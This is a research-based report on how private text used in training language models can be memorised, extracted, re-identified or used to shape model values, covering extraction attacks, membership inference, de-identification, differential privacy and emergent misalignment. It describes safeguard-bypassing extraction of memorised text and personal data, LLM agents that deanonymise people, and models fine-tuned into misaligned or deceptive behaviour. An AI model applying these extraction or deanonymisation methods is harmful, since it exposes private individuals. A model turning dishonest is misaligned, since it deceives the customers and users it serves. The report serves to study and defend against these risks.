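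The 2022 study measured these effects on a larger scale, using open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. It found that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of the collection. On a sample chosen to include a lot of repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The largest model also completed more of the sample when given longer prompts, 33% with 50 tokens and 65% with 450.

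To check whether bigger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%, so most of the difference must come from memorisation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) still lists repetition, model size and prompt length as factors in memorisation, along with the rarity of the text.

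By 2023 many people were using models trained to behave as chatbots, which seemed much less likely to repeat their training data. In one test, 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to long passages copied from known web text, compared with about 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chat training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, then found an odd kind of request that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and produce raw web text. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, including someone's email signature with their contact information.

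The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing, and the method worked on no other commercial model they tested. When they gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised, it completed only 3.5% of them, so a developer relying on that test would have missed nearly all of them. Post-training had made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

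### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, so they counted how many bits a model saved compared with a reference model that had only general knowledge. To find how much a model can memorise, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so any saving had to come from memory. As the datasets grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

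They give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- Average per token: 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion = about 0.002 bits.

If the model spread its capacity evenly across its training text, Priya's email, with about 40 tokens, would get less than a tenth of a bit. Recording the answer to one yes-or-no question takes a whole bit, so the model would store nothing recognisable from anybody.

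However, a model doesn't spread this capacity evenly across its training data. Suppose a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to store, on top of what the model already gets right from its general knowledge of English. The model could then store about 190 million such passages, though that is only 0.06% of the training data. Specific facts take even less space, at most about 33 bits for a ten-digit phone number. The real totals would be lower, because a model also uses its capacity for general patterns. But even with a tiny average capacity per token, it could store a great many secrets.

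Repeated text takes up more of this space because each repetition adjusts the weights in the same direction again. Unusual text also takes up more because its prediction penalty is large and general patterns can't reduce it. A model can correctly predict "regards" after "Kind" at the end of an email without remembering that email, but it can only get a random password right by storing it. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the data was almost entirely English and contained no duplicates. Seventeen of the 20 most memorised passages included text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

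The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to one with 8 billion is an extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of small models and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. That would reduce the average to about 0.0004 bits per token and the number of passages to about 43 million, which is still a lot.

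### Detecting what a model trained on

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of membership inference in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they trained 128 comparison models, each on a random half of a collection of web text, so any given text was in the training data of some models but not others. They compared how well the two groups predicted the text, then checked which group the target model resembled.

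The attack's score is how often it ranks a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When models were trained on the recommended amount of text in a single pass, as is common in large training runs, the attack never reached 0.7, and it scored 0.55 on the largest model. Two passes over half as much text raised the score for one model from 0.62 to 0.74. Text used late in training was also easier to detect.

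Of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 really were, but the researchers could not practically extract any of them from the model. Extracting even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

An outsider would struggle to do even this well, because training 128 copies of a commercial model would be far too expensive. Morris and colleagues estimate that simple detection of an average text is no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The model in their example trained on 1,875 per parameter. The difficulty of detection protects Priya from a stranger who wants to confirm that her email was in the data, but it also makes it harder for her to prove that a developer used it.

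### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the first few words.

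Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

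Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results still show that large models can store very long texts and that safeguards don't reliably stop them from reproducing those texts. The results show much less about private messages, because people have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the web, whereas Priya sent her email once.

### The Enron tests

The Enron emails are the closest thing researchers have to a public test of whether models memorise and reveal private mail. The first experiments used small models. For *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers trained a separate model on the outgoing mail of each Enron employee who had sent a secret such as a social security or credit card number. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that earlier studies had extracted email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and social security numbers from models trained on the Enron emails.

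Larger models also trained on the emails as part of the Pile. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tried to recover 3,238 email addresses from models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They left out Enron's own addresses, which anyone could guess from the employee's name. Given the 200 tokens that came before each address in the original email, the largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses correctly. Given only the person's name, and not where they worked, it got between 0% and 1.24% right, depending on the wording of the prompt.

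Huang and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised addresses but were poor at connecting them to people. The most successful prompt imitated the header that email software adds to a forwarded message, which suggests that the model was continuing familiar text. This prompt succeeded 1.24% of the time on addresses in the training data and 0.19% of the time on addresses that weren't, so at least some of the correct answers came from memory. Given the employer's domain and five example addresses, the model got 37% right, but a simple rule for guessing addresses from names got 47%.

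That last result has led some researchers to doubt much of the evidence that models leak personal details. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the text before a detail in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

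The newest test accounts for this objection and uses much larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) chose 200 Enron addresses after removing every one that followed an obvious pattern. They added 100 invented addresses to check whether a model was making things up, then gave each model ten attempts at each address.

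Next, they gave the models further training on 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. The training rewarded correct answers and contained no email addresses, but afterwards the models recovered more of them:

| Model | Parameters | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 |
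| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

None of the models produced an invented address. DeepSeek refused requests as often after the extra training as before, so a check on refusals would have missed the change. When Zhang and Mireshghallah asked it to list Enron addresses, about 82% of those it gave were genuine, both before and after the training.

The increases are probably somewhat overstated, because the table uses the version of each model that recovered the most addresses during training. The test also covers only one company's email addresses. Many websites have copies of the Enron collection, so the models may have seen these addresses far more often than they would see the contents of a private archive. Still, clues in the prompt can't explain how a model recovered 74 addresses that are hard to guess. Luo and colleagues' finding may hold for smaller models but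 not for the largest ones.

### Does post-training memorise less?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, which could make memorisation either less or more of a problem. There are fewer records to leak, but the model has plenty of room to store them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model (continues training the finished model on a small collection of text) on 10,000 work emails of 200 tokens each. Storing them all at 3 bits per token would take 6 million bits, about 1/4,800 of the model's estimated capacity.

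Developers may also train on a small collection several times. They do so at the end of training, and Hayes and colleagues found that text seen then was easiest to detect. When Morris and colleagues trained models on very small datasets, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens, but they were trained from scratch, and fine-tuning is often brief. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may reduce memorisation but does not eliminate it.

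A developer that trains on Tom's conversations can also reduce memorisation by having the model learn to predict only the chatbot's replies, not what Tom typed. But replies often repeat parts of the question, and the same study found that models can memorise personal details that appear only in the input.

*TRAP* (2026) presents a test built from messy hiring paperwork, including emails, recruiters' chats and interview transcripts. The model has to predict every word, but only the sensitive details count towards its score. That is the right thing to measure, because a model could fail to reproduce most of the wording of Priya's email and still complete "Hallam pays" with "£3.10".

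Conversations may give away less about their authors than one might fear. *Hubble* (2025) planted chat histories in the training data of a set of models built for studying memorisation. The models could not work out the description of the person behind a chat, even when they had memorised the chat well. But these were invented characters, and real people often state their name, job or illness outright.

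Reinforcement learning uses its source text less directly, but the Enron results show that it can still make text from pretraining easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite a similar finding by Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries and found that the models began to recite books by authors who weren't in the new training data. A developer could therefore leave private data out of post-training and still increase the risk that the model reveals private text from pretraining.

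### The most exposed kinds of private text

| Private text | Why a model might store it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email signatures | The same lines appear under every message a person sends | ChatGPT reproduced a signature in 2023 |
| Forwarded threads | Each reply repeats the earlier messages | Imitating a forwarded message worked best in Huang and colleagues' test |
| Passwords and access keys | They are unpredictable, and people paste them into several files | GPT-2 reproduced a random 87-character string that one document contained ten times |
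| Small fine-tuning sets | The model may see each record several times, late in training | Small models memorised very small datasets completely |
| A message seen once in pretraining | Little reason, unless it contains something very unusual | Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract the texts they detected most confidently |

If six people discuss a fault by email and each of ten replies quotes everything before it, the first message appears 11 times in the thread. An archive that keeps everyone's copy contains it 66 times, twice the number at which the largest GPT-2 had memorised every web address in the test. Deleting identical emails would still leave 11 copies, because each one is in a different email.

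*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses are particularly likely to leak from current models. People tend to write these in standard ways, often next to their names. Dana's surgery is less exposed because Priya mentioned it only once, in passing.

### How much should this worry anyone?

Sceptics can point out that in most of the experiments above, extraction usually fails, it can take thousands of attempts, and much of what it recovers is already on the web. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker is unlikely to recover a detail without the text that came before it, and anyone who has that text can usually read the detail there.

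They are largely right about a typical email that a model saw once during pretraining. Their argument about cost is weaker, because Nasr and colleagues spent only $200. The team could not choose whose details came out, though, so someone looking for Hallam's price would have a much harder job than someone collecting any phone numbers they could find. The rarity of leaks is also less reassuring for a company than for an individual. If one reply in a million contained a stranger's personal details, a service producing a billion replies a day would leak such details a thousand times a day.

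The argument that recovered text is already public depends partly on researchers' methods. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 because its training data was public, which limited the harm their work could do. Nasr and colleagues identified memorised passages by matching them against web text, so they would not have counted a private message that ChatGPT reproduced. When the original is private, a model may be the only place where a stranger can find it.

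Huang and colleagues' point about needing the preceding text fits the web better than the workplace, where many people have part of a document. If the packaging firm sends every customer the same shipping notice, Hallam's competitor already knows all of it except Hallam's name and price. But the competitor would still struggle to tell a real price from an invented one. Most of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real, but Zhang and Mireshghallah could check them only because they had the emails.

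The evidence about text that people wrote privately comes mainly from the Enron emails. It shows that small models trained on a person's mail can reveal secrets, and that large models can retain addresses from emails in their pretraining data. However, those emails have been public for years, and the chats in *Hubble* were planted. None of these experiments recovered a real user's conversation, or a company's purchased archive, from a commercial model. The claim that such a model could leak them is an inference from public text and small models. The inference is strong for text that repeats, such as signatures and passwords, but weak for a single remark about a colleague's surgery.

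## Can de-identification or differential privacy make private data safe to use?

The details a model is most likely to store, such as phone numbers and email signatures, are also among the easiest for software to find. Companies that sell or train on private text therefore usually start with de-identification, which changes the text before training. Differential privacy leaves the text unchanged but limits how much any one piece of it can affect the finished model.

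### How software finds names and numbers

Simple detectors look for patterns, such as nine digits grouped 3-2-4 near the letters "SSN", which are probably an American social security number. Names have no such pattern, so newer detectors use a language model to classify each word from its context. The software then deletes what it found, covers it with a label, or replaces it with a code or an invented name. Invented names help hide any real names the software misses, because a reader can't easily tell them apart.

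Suppose a company has 100 million emails, about as many as Spirit's sale agreement listed, with three identifiers in each. A tool that catches 99% of identifiers would miss 3 million of the 300 million. If the misses fall at random, about 3% of the emails would still contain at least one identifier. A tool that catches 95% would miss 15 million.

Even a 99% detection rate is optimistic. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for medical records, where tools caught between 86% and 99.6% of identifying details. Office documents can be harder. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on scanned tobacco-company files. Among documents that contained social security numbers, Microsoft's free tool, Presidio, caught them in 97%, Google's tool in 93%, Amazon's in 77%, and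 Microsoft's paid Azure service in 70%. The auditors recorded eleven kinds of sensitive detail, seven of which none of the four tools could detect.

A de-identification tool can be good at finding numbers and bad at finding other private details. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive details, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that a language model missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar text, whereas Presidio caught every social security number. Running several tools together should catch more private details but also remove more harmless text.

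The percentages also depend on what counts as an identifier. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) notes that test collections differ on whether to count, for example, the last four digits of a credit card or a business phone number. When Hsu and Berlin relabelled one popular collection and required some clue in the surrounding text, most of the original labels in five categories no longer qualified. A seller's promise of 99% therefore means little without the seller's definition of an identifier.

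A good tool would remove Priya, Tom and Dana from Priya's email. It would leave the £3.10 and "off for surgery until the 20th".

### Recognising someone without a name

Re-identification means connecting a record with the person it describes, usually by linking details that are harmless individually. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postcode, a date of birth and a gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. For years this worked best on structured tables. Re-identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled investigator hours, but with language models it now takes little effort.

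In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's writing, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their own profiles aren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably do worse with careful users.

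The same team tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum with their comments in others. They set the system to guess only when it was confident enough for about 90% of its guesses to be right. It matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An unnamed person is easier to identify when more text can be attributed to them, and a work mailbox may hold thousands of messages from the same writer.

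Agents also need fewer clues than older methods. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on film ratings that Netflix released without names in the 2000s. When given the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching program.

Wen and Li (2026) tested name removal in *AgentDoxx*. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person, and asked models to identify the speaker. They then ran Presidio on 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve model set-ups had identified the speaker. Afterwards, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a date.

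Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. But false details make the text less useful to a developer who wants to know how the work was done.

Those 143 interviews were chosen because models could solve them, and the people behind them had described themselves online. The rate was much lower for 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Wen and Li found 43 matches that held up when they checked them, or 3.4%, though they could not confirm the identities for certain. At the same rate, an archive covering 175,000 employees, as Spirit's did, would expose about 6,000 people.

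Writing style can also identify people, but mainly to someone who has other samples of their writing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the real author 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and 78.1% of the time when it had a prepared database of journalists' work. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, found that even a small model trained on one novelist's books predicts that novelist's other writing better than it predicts other people's. Few people have published as much as a journalist, so this threatens most office workers less than linking does, although a former employer could have years of their emails.

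### Why linked records struggle to count as anonymous

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer has a lot to gain from showing that its de-identification worked. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comments until 30 October 2026, set out three tests. The examples below come from the guidelines and from the law firm Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026).

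- No record isolation: the data contains no combination of details that belongs to only one person. Several people in an office may work in finance, and several may leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere, such as a marketing list with the same birth year, gender and area next to a name.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to deduce something specific about an identifiable person that they couldn't have guessed from general knowledge. If one report puts the pay of six engineers at €550,000 and another puts the pay of five of them at €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000.

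Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but its holder has to show that the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice.

Workplace archives are difficult to de-identify because a record is defined as everything in the data known to relate to one person, even if it is spread over many files and nobody knows the person's name. If "Employee 2231" replaces Dana's name throughout an archive, her emails, time cards and payslips still form one record. According to the guidelines, larger records are more likely to be unique.

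A few details can be enough to single out one employee. Each yes-or-no detail that applies to half the staff halves the number of people a record could describe. After 18 such details, fewer than one of 175,000 employees would be left on average, because 2^18 is about 262,000. A single date of absence lets an outsider rule out more people than one yes-or-no detail does. Dana's record would therefore almost certainly fail the isolation test. Someone could also compare it with her career history on LinkedIn, which is a problem for the linkage test, and then read her salary from the payslips, which is a problem for the inference test.

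The EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. A buyer could argue that the data is anonymous in its hands because an AI developer in another country, unlike a former colleague, has no reason to know when Dana was away. But the EDPB also considers whether the buyer could reasonably hire somebody else to re-identify people, and it expects AI agents to make this cheaper. It says a contract forbidding re-identification can support technical protections but can't replace them. The data as a whole is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a 3.4% success rate would be far too high.

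Removing the links between a person's records makes that person much harder to identify. In July 2026 the European Commission set rules for the search data that Google has to share with rival search engines. At most three related queries can share a code, so nobody receives a person's search history. d'Entremont and colleagues then tried to find 98,501 named people in a sample of this data, using conference programmes, other public sources and Google's Gemini. They found 93 of them (0.094%), at a labour cost of about €105 each. Only 5.7% of the suspected matches that Google could check were right, so an outsider without Google's help would not have known which matches were right.

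The researchers judged the risk of identification insignificant, partly because the rules require recipients to keep the data separate and submit to audits. They also pointed out that an average is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people, and that the rules protect the person who typed a search but not other people named in it. Still, the result is good evidence that de-identification can work when each record is short.

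Workplace buyers want long linked records, which is why the Spirit agreement required cleaning to preserve the links between records. No detector, however accurate, can make such records hard to recognise.

### A limit on what one text can change

Differential privacy compares two training runs that are identical except that one leaves out a single unit of text. The unit might be an email, a passage of fixed length, or everything one person wrote. If both runs are almost equally likely to produce any particular model, studying the finished model reveals very little about that unit.

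Formally, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one unit, and any set *S* of possible models:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

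Developers achieve this by changing how the model learns. Each training step calculates how each unit would adjust the weights, scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments, and adds random noise. The size limit removes most of the extra influence that unusual text has on the weights, and the noise hides much of the rest.

Suppose one of Hallam's competitors thinks there is an even chance that a model was trained on Priya's email. Under differential privacy, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. At ε = 2 that is about 7.4, so odds of 1 to 1 become at most 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 88% (7.4 ÷ 8.4). A competitor who started at 1% could reach at most about 7%. These are worst cases, and a real competitor would usually learn much less.

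The same arithmetic limits extraction. If a model that had never seen the email would complete "Hallam pays" with "£3.10" once in 1,000 tries, training on the email could raise that to at most about seven in 1,000. A long random password starts with almost no chance of appearing, so its chance stays close to zero. This guarantee is much firmer than a detector's because it covers details that nobody thought to look for.

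### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Google tested the model for memorisation on about a million samples of its training data, much as Carlini and colleagues had done, and found none. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

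Differential privacy made the model much weaker. The first three rows of the table are Google's own test scores. The last row is from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured how many of a model's statements were accurate.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
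| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of statements on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google's team describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for all of the gap with Gemma 3, which also benefited from a newer training recipe. The biggest loss was on trivia, which makes sense because answering obscure questions requires remembering facts that few documents mention, and the privacy method is designed to limit that kind of memorization.

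### Ten emails are not one email

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, about 770 words, but people write more than that. If Priya's writing fills ten sequences, each one can multiply an attacker's odds that her writing was in the data by e^2, so all ten can multiply them by e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee has weakened from ε = 2 to ε = 20, and an attacker who starts with even odds could in principle become 99.9999998% certain. The allowance δ also grows, from about one in 10 billion to nearly 1%. The guarantee therefore gives Priya almost no protection against an attacker trying to learn whether her writing was in the data.

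At 400 words a day, she would write enough to fill ten sequences in about four weeks. Her emails could be scattered over far more than ten, since training packs short documents together with other people's. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because each copy of a document counts separately. Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, which would weaken the guarantee for that document to about ε = 14.

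The bound describes the worst case, and the memorisation test suggests that the real risk was far lower. Developers could apply the limit to each person instead of each passage, so that it covers everything Priya wrote. That requires knowing who wrote what, which is difficult for web pages but easy for chatbot accounts and staff mailboxes. Reaching the same ε would also take more noise or more people.

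A less demanding compromise is to pretrain on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private records. Google's team warns that the model can still hold anything it memorised during pretraining, and that calling it private gives a false sense of security. The warning is fair where the pretraining data contains people's details. But if the private archive is used only in fine-tuning, differential privacy does protect it, and that is what the people who wrote it would care about most.

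Differential privacy can also apply to the text itself, by producing altered or synthetic versions for release. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) found that Azure's commercial tool failed to protect 74% of the information in one medical dataset. Differential privacy reduced the risk but made the text much less useful.

### Cheaper protections

Removing duplicates is the easiest protection to recommend, because it usually improves the model as well. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage appearing ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. But deleting identical emails leaves the copies quoted in replies, so a developer has to compare passages rather than whole messages. Even comparing passages won't remove a phone number that appears in fifty different emails.

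Training on users' devices keeps the original text on those devices. Each phone calculates how its owner's messages would adjust a small model and sends only the adjustment to a server, which averages it with thousands of others. Google has trained its phone keyboard's suggestions this way. The adjustments can reveal text, so companies combine them before anyone can inspect them, but the finished model can still memorise text. The method suits small models better than ones with hundreds of billions of parameters, and it does not protect people when a company sells an archive it already holds.

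Output filters check a model's reply before the user sees it. A filter can block phone numbers, or anything that copies a long passage of the training data. Ippolito and colleagues built one in 2023 that blocked every exact copy, but small changes to the prompt still produced near-copies. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the filter. Instructing a model to protect privacy has limits too. When Wen and Li told models not to identify the speakers in their interviews, average accuracy at identifying them fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching.

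Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data after training. Because retraining a large chatbot is expensive, most research focuses on shortcuts, such as brief extra training that penalises the model for reproducing the unwanted text.

There is little good evidence that these shortcuts remove information rather than hide it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights, a common way to reduce the computing power it needs, raised the share of "forgotten" knowledge it kept from 21% to 83%.

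Those tests covered the methods of 2024, and later methods may do better. But in the Enron experiments described in the previous section, harmless training on Wikipedia questions made models reveal more email addresses, which is another reason to doubt unlearning. A developer that makes a model unlearn Dana's details and then trains it further would need to check again whether the model reveals them. Under the European rules on anonymous models, the developer would also have to show that nobody could reasonably get the details back. A company that can't afford to retrain is therefore safer leaving the data out.

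### Harms that remain

All these methods reduce the chance that somebody learns a particular fact about a particular person, but they don't address whether that person agreed to the use. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) says that removing words gives a misplaced sense of safety. It treats contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that suit its original setting, as a separate approach. Even if a developer removes Dana's name perfectly and trains with a strong privacy guarantee, neither she nor Priya has had a say. Some people wouldn't mind the use with those protections in place, but others would still object to it.

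Trade secrets are harder to protect, because differential privacy is meant to let a model learn whatever many texts have in common. If Priya's firm sets every price with the same formula, the formula appears in hundreds of emails, and a model could learn it without depending on any one of them. Removing names wouldn't hide the formula either. The firm could delete its prices and formulas, but a buyer who wants to teach an agent to prepare quotes is paying for those.

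| Harm | What helps | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats someone's phone number | Detectors, removing duplicates, differential privacy | Detectors miss some; the guarantee weakens if the number is in many passages |
| Someone reading the archive recognises Dana | Cutting the links between records, altering distinctive details | The archive loses much of its value |
| Someone confirms that a model trained on Priya's email | Differential privacy | Weak if the unit is a passage and she wrote many |
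| Thieves steal a central store of messages | Training on devices | No use for archives a company already holds |
| Someone withdraws their data after training | Training again without it | Expensive, and shortcuts may only hide the data |
| A rival learns Hallam's price | Differential privacy, if the price appears only once or twice | Detectors built for personal data leave prices in |
| A rival benefits from the firm's pricing method | None, short of leaving the method out | Differential privacy lets shared patterns through |
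| A developer uses Dana's information without asking her | None | Only a choice offered to her beforehand would help |

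## How could private data shape what a model values?

Removing Dana's name from an archive doesn't remove the way her colleagues treated her, and a model could learn from that too. Here, a model's values are the priorities its behaviour shows across situations. Suppose Hallam asks the packaging firm's AI agent why an order is late, and the real reason is that someone forgot to book a lorry. The agent could admit this or blame the haulier. One answer is little evidence of its values, but an agent that puts the firm's interests ahead of the customer's in hundreds of varied cases has that priority, whether or not it wants anything. Researchers measure values in roughly this way, by giving a model many scenarios and counting its choices.

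Private data could change a model's priorities in four ways. The model could imitate how people behave at work, learn to please the users who rate it, pick up behaviour that somebody planted in the data, or absorb the habits of the people and companies that supplied it. No published study appears to have trained a model on workplace records and then measured its values, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text and from simulated users.

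### Imitating how people work

Workplace records contain good and bad conduct. One support agent refunds a customer after the deadline because the firm was at fault. Another follows a manager's instruction not to mention a defect until the customer has signed. Pretraining teaches a model to continue both conversations. Training on enough conversations like the second could change how the model behaves when it answers customers itself.

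Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread like this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also got it from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. This matters for workplace records because an employee who misleads a customer usually tries to sound reasonable.

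Wang and colleagues also found a likely explanation inside the model. Using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns, they found one that was active in every misaligned model they examined. This pattern responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad answers in the misaligned models. The model had probably learned such characters in pretraining, and training on bad advice made it more likely to act like one. If so, a model trained on messages in which staff lie about delivery dates might become dishonest about other things too.

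It is unclear how much bad data this takes, and the results are too uneven to support any particular safe threshold. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data for two small open models. With 1% bad data, one model's honesty score fell by a quarter and the other's by 8%. On a separate test of deception, however, the second model deceived in 21% of cases with 5% bad data, compared with 26% with none.

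Language models wrote the bad examples in all these experiments. Text by people has had much less effect so far. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from real projects and on people's wrong answers to maths questions. Once they excluded models that had started to ramble, under 1% of the remaining models' answers were misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for human text that might make a model misaligned. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns in four open models, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these pages produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and about a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new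 questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration produced misaligned answers as much as 10.4% of the time, with far fewer incoherent answers.

This makes a raw archive look less dangerous than one that a language model has rewritten into worked examples, a common way to prepare data for post-training. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording made the difference. If it was the format, support tickets could have the same effect without any rewriting, because a customer's complaint and the reply already form a question and an answer.

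Model size may matter too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and that stopping training a little early often prevented it. But Vetter and colleagues found misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters trained on bad advice, so any size threshold probably depends on the data.

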